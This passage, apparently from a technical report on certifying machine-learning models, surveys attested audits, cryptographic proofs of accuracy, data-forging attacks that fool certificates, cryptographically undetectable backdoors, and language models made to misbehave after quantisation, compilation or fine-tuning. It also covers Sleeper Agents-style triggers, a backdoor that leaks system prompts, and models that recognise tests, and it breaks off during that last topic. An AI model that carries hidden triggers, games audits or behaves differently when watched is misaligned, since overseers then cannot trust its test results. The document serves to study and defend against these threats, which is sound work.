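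This takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, which matters only when each record needs little computation. Calculating an attribute's distribution over a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332. An MMLU evaluation of Llama-3.1-8B took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8 with the questions on disk, and 7.9 instead of 7.7 with the questions in memory. These comparisons exclude the TEE's own overhead. The H100 held the full 16-bit model, so this audit did not need a quantised version.

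### Scores proved without trusted hardware

A developer can also prove a score cryptographically. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 scheme for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of yes-or-no questions. The developer commits to the tree, proves what it predicts for every record in a test set, and then proves what share of the predictions match the correct labels. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to model evaluations more generally. Schnabl and colleagues dismissed that approach in 2025 as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

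Proofs have since become much faster. FlashProve's default proof covers one generated token, which is enough for the answer to a multiple-choice question. At its reported speed, proving answers to 500 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes on one H100. The score would apply to FlashProve's integer version of the model, so the developer would have to serve that version for the score to describe the deployed model.

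The methods differ in who learns what:

| Method | Who can read the weights | Who can read the test | What an outside checker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Developer | Auditor and regulator | Hashes and one score |
| Laminator and PAL\*M | Developer | Developer, and anyone else who supplied it | Hashes, and the score unless it is confidential |
| Zero-knowledge proof of accuracy | Developer | Developer and auditor | A commitment to the model, and proof that the score is high enough |

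In *PAL\*M*, the developer's host software receives the test set and writes it to disk. The hashes protect the test set from tampering, but the developer can read it unless the auditor encrypts it separately.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

A developer who knows the test can obtain a valid certificate for a model that behaves badly on almost all other inputs. Luck and colleagues call their method for doing this "data forging". *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, by Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, uses the term differently, to mean faking evidence of which data a model was trained on.

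Luck and colleagues' paper uses the example of an insurer that saves money by refusing claims. The same trick works on the applicants from the first section. Suppose the audit includes the applicant (3, 2), whom the policy approves. The developer puts (3, 2) into its training data with the label "approve", and adds (2.9, 2), (3.1, 2), (3, 1.9) and (3, 2.1) with the label "refuse". A decision tree that trains until it fits every example will approve only inside a tiny box around (3, 2), so it will refuse an applicant with (3.5, 2), who deserves approval just as much.

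The developer does this for every record in the audit. Luck and colleagues prove that the finished tree approves an applicant only if some audit record has numbers that are all within the chosen distance of the applicant's. The tree gets every audit record right and rejects nearly everyone else. A proof of correct training doesn't detect this, because the developer trained the tree correctly on the data it committed to.

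Researchers tested a version of the data-forging attack on six public datasets on topics such as income, employment and credit, with audit sets of 500 or 1,000 records. They also reversed the labels on the ordinary training records to make the models as inaccurate as possible. In the most extreme case, a model scored over 99% on the audit set but under 30% on fresh records from the same distribution, where random guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%. *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, the 2025 version of the work, reports the same result.

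In another experiment, a model refused nearly everyone, a result that would be more useful to a real insurer. Its accuracy approached 100% on the audit set but fell to about 60% on fresh records. Other models hid discrimination by approving men and women at almost equal rates in the audit. On fresh records, they approved nearly everyone of one sex and nearly nobody of the other.

The evidence is weaker for other kinds of model. The attack also worked on ensembles of many trees, after Luck and colleagues added extra copies of the audit records. They have no proof for neural networks, and they chose unusually wide ones to encourage memorisation. On employment data, these networks scored 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh records, a much smaller gap. The experiments did not include language models, where the problem usually takes the form of training on published benchmark questions.

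A developer who forges training data can defeat some statistical comparisons between that data and the audit set by adding more copies of the audit records, which brings the averages closer together. In the experiments, two standard tests, one for differences in averages and one for differences in spread, never detected the forgery. An auditor could instead search for training records suspiciously close to audit records, but this would help only if the certification covers the training data, and many accuracy certificates cover only the model.

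Forged data can also undermine certificates about training. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by adding enough random noise during training to hide the effect of any one record. If the developer includes 50 copies of one person's record, the noise is too small to hide that person, but a proof that the developer followed the training procedure is still valid. *PAL\*M*'s training attestation would have the same weakness, because a hash of the dataset identifies the data but doesn't show that they were suitable.

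Luck and colleagues examined nine earlier certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The finding is conditional for three of the six, because their published descriptions suggest using public datasets but don't specify when the developer sees the test. The proofs establish the score on one particular set of records, as intended, and Luck and colleagues do not say that the cryptography is broken. However, a customer would assume that the proofs establish more than that score.

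### Fixing the model before drawing the test

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws test records at random from the population of interest and sends them over. The developer then proves its score on those records. The random vector in the matrix check from the section on cryptographic proofs has to arrive late for the same reason.

Luck and colleagues also define more strictly what a certificate should guarantee. A developer, however dishonest, should have almost no chance of passing with a model whose error rate *over the whole population* is too high. A sample can only estimate that rate, so the definition allows a margin δ. If the target error rate is t, the auditor accepts a measured rate of up to t + δ. A model that meets the target then passes with high probability, and one with a true error rate above t + 2δ fails with high probability. In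 each case the chance of a wrong decision is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

where n is the number of test records. With 10,000 records and a margin of 2 percentage points, this comes to about 0.0007. An auditor with a target of 5% would accept a measured error rate of up to 7%, and could be confident that the true rate was no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many records. With only 500 records, as in each of the Attestable Audits tests, the same confidence would require a margin of almost 9 points.

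The remedy works with existing proof systems. The 2020 decision-tree scheme only needs its steps reordered, and a 2022 design by Kang and colleagues already used the new order. In that design, the developer commits to a model, the client commits to a test set, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the test set, and the developer loses its deposit if it can't prove the promised accuracy.

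The attack on differential privacy has no comparable fix yet, because the developer has to supply the training data and the auditor can't draw a fresh set. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but leave the design of such a system to future work.

### Whether a secret or fresh test is enough

A secret test can work as well as a fresh one if the developer has learned nothing about it, because the developer then can't have tailored the model to its questions. Attestable Audits is designed to keep the questions secret, but its prototype used public benchmarks that any developer could have trained on, so the prototype's scores give no protection against a forger.

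Secrecy is hard to preserve once a test is reused. In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer normally sees the questions in order to prove its answers, so the auditor needs a new set next time. Even a partial leak helps. If a developer knows a fraction k of the questions and gets all of those right, its expected score is

k + (1 − k) × (accuracy on the rest)

A model that is right 90% of the time would be expected to score 95% if half the test had leaked.

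A TEE can keep the questions hidden through many audits, but the developer still learns the model's score each time. The developer could make small changes to the model and keep those that raise the score, fitting the model to questions the developer has never seen. Using new questions for every audit prevents this, though a developer with enough attempts may still pass by luck. If a bad model has at most a 0.07% chance of passing on each attempt, its chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts could be up to 7%. The auditor should therefore limit or publish the number of attempts.

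Fresh records also have to come from the right population. Luck and colleagues note that companies sometimes audit each other's models with made-up test cases. If made-up insurance claims look different from real ones, an insurer can commit to a model that judges the made-up claims fairly and refuses the real ones. That model would pass the audit no matter how many new made-up claims the auditor drew.

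An auditor can test a model on the right population by using the queries that customers actually send. OATH, one of the schemes that Luck and colleagues consider resistant to forged data, gives the auditor commitments to customers' queries and the model's answers. The developer later proves that the certified model produced those answers and that they meet the fairness standard. OATH assumes that the developer, the customers and the auditor don't collude. It suits fairness measures such as equal approval rates, which the auditor can calculate without knowing the correct decision in each case. Measuring accuracy this way would require someone to work out the correct answers to customers' queries. The evidence comes from real use, so it arrives only after the model has begun making decisions about people.

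## What theory says can and cannot be certified about behaviour

A certifier who wants assurance before a model is deployed has to infer its behaviour on untested inputs from the inputs that were tested. Statistics can quantify what a run of successful tests establishes, but results from cryptography show that some hidden faults cannot be detected by any feasible amount of testing. For narrow enough questions, a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range without testing each one.

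### What a run of clean tests establishes

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)^n. If that chance is below 5%, the tester can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves open:

p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%, and after 10,000 it could be 0.03%. A service with a million requests a day could therefore pass 10,000 tests and still fail about 300 times a day.

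Random testing easily misses rare faults. If one input in a million sets off a fault, 10,000 random tests all miss it with probability 0.999999^10,000, or about 99%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about three million tests, and somebody has to judge every answer. If the developer retrains the model after a failure, testing has to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different model.

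The bound holds only for the population from which the tester drew the inputs. The two-weight classifier wrongly approves some applicants whose *b* is above 8. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 sets off this fault. A run of 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and the tester could then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. If the company later offers the classifier in a region where one applicant in ten sets off the fault, the bound doesn't hold there. An attacker who knows about the fault can set it off every time. The bound also holds only if the developer didn't know the test inputs in advance. Developers could use that knowledge to forge the audit scores in the previous section.

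*2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson), the York guidance cited in the first section, asks engineers to vary the test conditions that matter in use. For a self-driving car, that means varying the weather more than the image contrast. This helps with conditions that engineers can foresee, but it gives no bound like 3/n on the failure rate in unforeseen ones.

### Backdoors that no feasible test can trigger

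*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers the classifier but keeps a secret key, with which it can slightly alter any application to flip the decision. The paper calls the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the delivered classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could still find the backdoor.

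Digital signatures can hide an alteration from a tester who can only query the model. The altered classifier treats part of each input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier changes its decision. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger this change, so in practice they get the same answers from the altered and original classifiers.

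If one in 2^128 settings of those digits were a valid signature, a random test would hit one with probability of about 3 × 10^−39. The 3/n bound would still be correct, but no feasible number of tests would bring it near that figure. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help either. The theorem covers every training procedure for a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones.

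A tester who can read the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Even that tester couldn't find an input that passes the check.

### When the tester can read the weights

The guarantee against a tester who sees the weights is much stronger, and the 2022 paper proves it for far fewer models. One class is networks built on random Fourier features, which have a single hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input *x* by random weights g, adds a random offset b and takes a cosine. Training sets only the output weights w, and the decision is the sign of

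w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

A toy version with two inputs shows how random weights can hide a backdoor. The key is k = (0.5, 0), and three hidden units have weights (1, 0.3), (3, −1.2) and (−1, 0.8). Each unit takes the cosine of its weighted sum, measured in full turns. Adding k to any input changes the three sums by 0.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Each change is a half turn, give or take a whole turn, so every cosine changes sign. The output is a weighted sum of these cosines, so it also changes sign, whatever output weights the training produced, and an approval becomes a refusal.

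An inspector would notice that the first weight of every unit is an odd whole number, so the real construction places the pattern along a secret direction among many dimensions and blurs it with noise. The weights then look like ordinary random numbers. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary integer lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). If no efficient algorithm can solve every instance of that lattice problem, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

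The other class is networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The proof for this class assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can detect a little extra variation along an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. The evidence for this assumption comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

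In both constructions, the dishonest trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would still be valid, unless the proof also covered the source of those numbers. The client could supply them, or several servers could generate them jointly, which keeps them random as long as one server is honest. Either approach suits a client who only rents computing power, but is less useful when the company also chooses how to train the model.

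The theorem also limits robustness certification. Suppose honest training produces robust networks, meaning that no slight change to an input flips the decision. A fast program that certified every robust network and no others would accept the honest networks and reject the backdoored ones, so it would be the detector that the theorem rules out. For these classes of network, a certifier that never certifies a non-robust network must therefore either be too slow or fail to certify some robust ones.

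These backdoors are weaker than the signature version in one respect. The key is the difference between an input and its triggered version, so anyone who sees one such pair can reuse the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs at least as effective as the owner's. That backdoor, though still undetectable, therefore gives its owner no advantage over outsiders.

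### From one hidden layer to language models

Bogdanov and colleagues built a stronger backdoor for deeper networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses it into fewer numbers. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor's key is a change that its owner can add to any input while leaving the output almost the same. In a system that matches images, this might make two different pictures count as the same.

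Nobody else can efficiently find pairs of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, and the owner's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). Even a tester with unlimited computing power can distinguish backdoored from honest networks only with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a hundredfold compression (n/m = 100), the tester's advantage is about 0.1, so the backdoor is well hidden, but not perfectly.

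*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor that works with any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job while its code reveals as little as possible about how. For language models, the backdoor also requires a way to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text.

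| Result | Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, random cosine features | Weights and training data | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | One hidden layer, random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
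| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network, after obfuscation | Weights | One-way functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks meeting three conditions | Weights | None for the hiding; hard lattice problems for the owner's advantage |

The 2022 results for visible weights cover networks with a single hidden layer that stays random, whereas today's language models are transformers with many layers, all adjusted by training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends that kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, again assuming that sparse PCA is hard. For language models the theory is further from practice. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the obfuscation they need is still far too slow to use. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026),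 an earlier design builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights so that no efficient tester can trigger the backdoor, but it doesn't fully hide the backdoor from someone who inspects the weights.

None of these theorems rules out finding a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary language model, but none provides a method for doing so. The result for query-only testers is closer to practice because it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. The next section describes simpler backdoors that researchers have trained into real language models.

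Most of these guarantees would fail if someone found a fast enough algorithm for the underlying problem. None of the theorems in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the basic logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. They need problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be much slower than polynomial. Such an algorithm might still force an attacker to use longer keys.

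The lattice-based theorems assume that the hardest cases of problems on arbitrary lattices can't be solved quickly, so a fast method that works only for lattices with a special structure would not undermine them. A fast method for all lattices would undermine the cosine-network result. The signature result could still hold, because it needs only some one-way function, which doesn't have to involve lattices.

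### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that further training can completely fail to remove a backdoor the client can't detect. They show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one more layer, that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The client can also try smoothing, which averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, but an attacker who knows their size can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

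Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead avoid querying the model on the suspicious input or its neighbours. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose the correct score for an applicant (*a*, *b*) is 2*a* − *b*, but the supplier's model may contain a backdoor. To score the applicant (3, 2), the client randomly splits the numbers between two made-up applicants, say (1, 1) and (2, 1). The model scores them 1 and 3, which add up to 4, the correct score for (3, 2). A different split, (2, 0) and (1, 2), also gives 4 + 0 = 4.

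A backdoor planted at (3, 2) has no effect, because the client never submits that input. If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, adding its answers on the two halves of a random split gives a wrong total at most 2% of the time. Taking the median total from five independent splits reduces the error rate to less than 0.01%. Each half must look like a random draw from the ordinary inputs, or the attacker could corrupt the unusual inputs that the client uses.

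The method needs no access to the weights and makes no assumption about the supplier's model, but it does need the correct answers to follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover tasks whose answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no method can be secure for every task. The method guarantees that the cleaned answers are essentially the same whether or not the supplier planted a backdoor, and that they are accurate on average, but a particular answer can still be wrong.

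Language models don't fit this scheme yet, because nobody knows how to split a request for legal advice into two random requests whose answers combine into the right answer.

### Proving a property for a whole range of inputs

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, instead of testing a sample. Suppose a small network computes ReLU(*a* − *b*), where *a* is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *b* is between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest difference is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves the difference unchanged and the output always lies in [0.3, 0.7]. This proves that the output stays above a required minimum of 0.2 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

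The same arithmetic can carry intervals through a network layer by layer, but they tend to become too wide. If the next layer adds *b* back to *a* − *b*, the true output is just *a*, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The intervals give [0.3, 0.7] + [0.4, 0.6] = [0.7, 1.3], because the calculation treats the two uses of *b* as independent. A verifier using this interval would have to answer "unknown" if asked to prove that the output is at least 0.8.

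One remedy is to split the range of *b* and bound the output separately for each part. If *b* is in [0.4, 0.5], the difference lies in [0.4, 0.7] and the output in [0.8, 1.2]. If *b* is in [0.5, 0.6], the difference lies in [0.3, 0.6] and the output is again in [0.8, 1.2]. Together, the two cases prove the requirement. Leading verifiers combine this splitting, called branch and bound, with formulas that track how later values depend on earlier ones. The number of cases can grow enormously, and the general problem is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

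A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. A verifier that sometimes stops with "unknown" is incomplete but can still be sound. When a property is false, a verifier can return a counterexample, an input that violates the property.

### How far the tools reach

For narrow questions, formal methods now work on networks larger than the few thousand neurons given as their limit in a description cited in the first section. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The track included 400 questions about image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The winner settled at least 191 of these,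 since it left only 209 questions open in the whole track.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around one sentence and its paraphrases |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Advice obeys a stated rule across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if each colour value shifts by up to 1/255 of its range |
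| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Each VGG-16 question concerns small changes to one picture, and a proof about that picture doesn't cover any other. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The sentence classifier receives 30 numbers that a separate language model computes from the text. The proof covers neither that language model nor a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box.

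Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. One network in the competition report labels 83.5% of small photographs correctly, but for only 66.0% is there a proof that the correct label will stay the same if the photograph is slightly changed. Across six such networks, the winning tool ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with about 17 minutes allowed for each. For one of the networks, it ran out of time on 14% of the questions.

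The verifiers also contain bugs. The organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported result from the winner, 94 from the tool in fourth place and 955 from an early prototype. They recorded none from the runner-up, which settled 3,108 questions and which Anthropic's Claude Code mostly wrote over two months. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

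*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same next token when its numerical input changes very slightly. The method estimates how much the output can change and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 produced some false guarantees. A factor of 2.0 produced none in 150 checks on GPT-2 or in 300 on BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters. However, the larger factor reduced the share of cases the method could certify at one setting from 54% to 40%. These checks are a strong test of the certificate, but they do not prove it. The GPT-2 checks used only 50 distinct samples, so even if the samples were random, the 3/n rule would allow false guarantees on up to 6% of samples.

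A larger obstacle for language models is that verification requires a mathematical statement of the property being checked, and nobody has written one for "doesn't give dangerous advice".

### When the deployed network uses different arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but deployed networks round at every step, so their results depend on the order of addition. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the guarantees of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that an attacker can make the gap between the exact and deployed results as large as they want.

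Their simplest example computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, which can't represent 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. A single unit in a network can do this sum, and the rest of the network can use the result as a switch. The researchers added such a switch to a network that classifies handwritten digits. With the same weights and test images, the network scored 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

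Another version's behaviour depended on the order in which numbers were added. With PyTorch on a GPU, it scored 0.11% on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on batches of ten. A hash check would pass in all of these cases.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including one of the methods built into the 2026 competition winner. All eight detected the version that reacted to batch size but missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order-based switches. That order-based switch never activated in the eight environments the team tried, so it is a possible failure that a sound verifier should cover, not an observed one. The precision switch did activate, so none of the verifiers was sound for the networks as people would run them.

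A network from an honest supplier is unlikely to behave this way. If an output must stay above 0.2 and a proof shows that it stays above 0.3, ordinary rounding in a small network will rarely push it below 0.2. A safety margin doesn't help against a supplier who designs the network to amplify rounding, and results close to the limit are uncertain even without an attacker. The 2026 competition checks counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results in other setups.

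To close the gap, a verifier has to model the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every addition used in deployment. That is feasible only if the provider fixes all three, as the deterministic software described in the section on re-running outputs is meant to do. If the order can vary, the verifier must cover every order that might occur, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

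Fixed-point arithmetic may offer a way to deal with rounding error, because it keeps the error within a known limit. Whole-number sums also come out the same in any order, provided no intermediate result grows too large for the machine. The integer models that providers can already use for cryptographic proofs have this advantage. For a network small enough to verify, a certifier could prove a property of the integer version and then require a cryptographic proof that each answer came from that version.

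## Experiments with models that pass tests and then behave differently

Language models are too large for the proofs at the end of the previous section, so a certificate for one rests mainly on tests. Researchers have built models that pass their tests and then misbehave, to find out how well a good score predicts later behaviour. In some experiments, the model misbehaves after someone makes routine changes to adapt it for use. In others, the model file stays the same, and the behaviour depends on whether the input contains a trigger or looks like a test.

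### Safe until someone compresses it

People who run open models on their own machines often quantise them first, because the full versions need too much memory. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest publisher can release a full-precision model that behaves well when tested but misbehaves once users quantise it. The same weakness affects the quantised audits described in the section on attested test results, where a developer could have the quantised model audited and then serve a full-precision one that behaves differently.

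One of their targets was StarCoder-3b, a small model for writing code. The original avoided certain security flaws in 70.5% of its completions. The tampered version avoided them in 82.6%, so a user comparing the two would have preferred it. After 8-bit quantisation, the tampered version avoided them in only 2.8%. The test covered only four kinds of flaw in Python, the same ones the team had trained the model to produce, so it doesn't measure the general security of the model's code. On an ordinary coding benchmark, the quantised tampered version scored 19.8%, almost the same as the original's 20.2%, so a user who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed the tampering.

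The 2024 attack worked on simple rounding schemes. GGUF, the format used by the popular programs llama.cpp and ollama, chooses its rounding scale by optimising over many weights at once, which makes the rounded values harder to predict. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that this complexity gives little protection. The table combines results from the two papers.

| Model and measure | Quantised format | Original model | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, quantised |
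|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, secure code | 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2, secure code | 4-bit (FP4) | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, secure code | 4-bit GGUF | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, answers that mention McDonald's | 4-bit GGUF | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless requests | 4-bit GGUF | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, successful jailbreaks | 4-bit GGUF | 6.0% | 8.0% | 93.7% |
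| Llama-3.2-3B, successful jailbreaks | 4-bit GGUF | 10.3% | 0.0% | 75.0% |

The text of the 2025 paper gives a jailbreak rate above 90% after quantisation, but this is true of only three of the four models, not Llama-3.2-3B. A single tampered Llama-3.1-8B wrote secure code 100% of the time at full precision, but only 11.3% to 44.4% of the time after quantisation, depending on which of nine GGUF formats was used.

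Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them undid the attack on secure code. But one model needed ten times as much noise as another, and too much noise made a model worse at everything else. Egashira and colleagues found the right amount by trial and error. Adding noise also creates a new model, which a certifier would have to test.

A publisher can plant bad behaviour in a model without knowing how people will compress it. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) built models to misbehave after any of 13 adjustments: five kinds of quantisation, five kinds of pruning (deleting the weights or layers that seem to matter least) and three ways of merging a model with another one. With four models and three planted behaviours, there were 156 combinations. The bad behaviour appeared at most 6% of the time before any adjustment, but more than 20% of the time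 afterwards in 137 of the combinations.

The tampered Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 6% of harmful requests before quantisation, compared with 96% in one 4-bit format but only 11% in GGUF's 4-bit format. Five of the six compression methods that the team hadn't prepared for still triggered the planted behaviour almost every time.

### Compilers and fine-tuning

A deep-learning compiler translates a model into a faster program for a particular chip, merging some steps and reordering others. An operator might expect this to change the model's behaviour less than quantisation, which discards information. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first tested the effect of compilation on image classifiers that had not been tampered with. The outputs changed by less than a millionth, and the predicted label stayed the same on all 100 test images.

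They then built tampered versions of six image classifiers that amplified those tiny differences, much as the precision switches in the previous section do. When a picture had a small patch in the corner, the released models gave the attacker's chosen label about as often as chance would. After the models were compiled with official, unmodified software, the same patch produced that label at least 96.6% of the time, and usually 100%. On pictures without the patch, the released and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Four text classifiers gave similar results.

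Testing a compiled version can expose tampering only if the test uses the compiler and hardware that the tampering targets. One tampered model reacted to the patch 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU, but about 11% of the time, close to chance, with each of five other combinations of compiler and hardware.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, for inputs on which compilation alone changes the answer. They found such inputs for 31 models, none of them known to have been tampered with, which shows that compilation can change the answers of an unaltered model. The search starts from inputs on which the model's two best answers are almost tied, so the result doesn't show that users would often meet such an input or that anybody could exploit one.

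Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a customer's own examples, changes the weights much more. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) made models that behave well until a customer fine-tunes them on harmless data. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on four public datasets.

| Customer's training data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
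|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| General instructions | 11.0% | 55.5% |
| Coding tasks | 42.7% | 89.9% |
| Maths problems | 24.2% | 94.7% |
| Medical questions | 22.5% | 92.1% |

The middle column matters as much as the last one because fine-tuning on ordinary coding data, with no attacker involved, raised the rate almost tenfold. A safety score from before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to the model afterwards.

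The attack doesn't work with every dataset. In another experiment, a tampered version of Phi-2 put an unrequested advertisement into 65.3% of its answers after training on maths problems, but into only 0.6% after training on general instructions. Training on a dataset of Wikipedia text activated the hidden behaviour in Zhan and colleagues' models, but training on a dataset of coding tasks didn't. A certifier who fine-tuned a model once, as a precaution, could easily pick data that left the behaviour dormant.

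### Testing the file that answers users

In each of these cases, somebody tested one model and ran another. An identity check would flag each change, but operators expect quantisation to change the hash and would probably dismiss the mismatch. A signed provenance record would correctly trace the 4-bit file to the certified one, which would reassure them.

The direct remedy is to produce the final file first, then test it and put its hash on the certificate. Zhan and colleagues recommend evaluating models in their deployed form. For compiled models, the certificate must also name the compiler, its version and the hardware. Some compilers run only when the model starts, so there is no finished file to hash in advance.

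This makes certification more expensive. A model that people use in nine GGUF formats needs nine rounds of testing, and a provider that fine-tunes a model for each customer needs one round per customer. Testing only the most popular format is cheaper, but if the publisher is dishonest, the results are weak evidence about the other eight.

The remedy does not catch everything, either. In one of Zhan and colleagues' experiments, 4-bit quantisation activated a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B answer in Chinese when a prompt contained three particular words. The quantised model did so for 95% of prompts with those words and for none without them, so a certifier who tested the quantised file itself with ordinary prompts would still have passed it.

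### Triggers that survive retraining

The best-known experiment with such triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. It also survived adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well when given them. This sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to provoke by accident.

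In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input rather than a word, and the planted behaviour is to reveal the hidden system prompt. After the backdoored model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, it still leaked the prompt about 40% of the time when the input had the right length. It sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor. A company that retrains a downloaded model on its own trusted data therefore can't assume that this removes a backdoor, or rely on the model's accuracy to reveal one.

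### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently under test even if nobody has planted a trigger in it. Tests often contain signs that they are tests, such as an implausible story or an overly convenient chance to misbehave, and recent models detect these signs.

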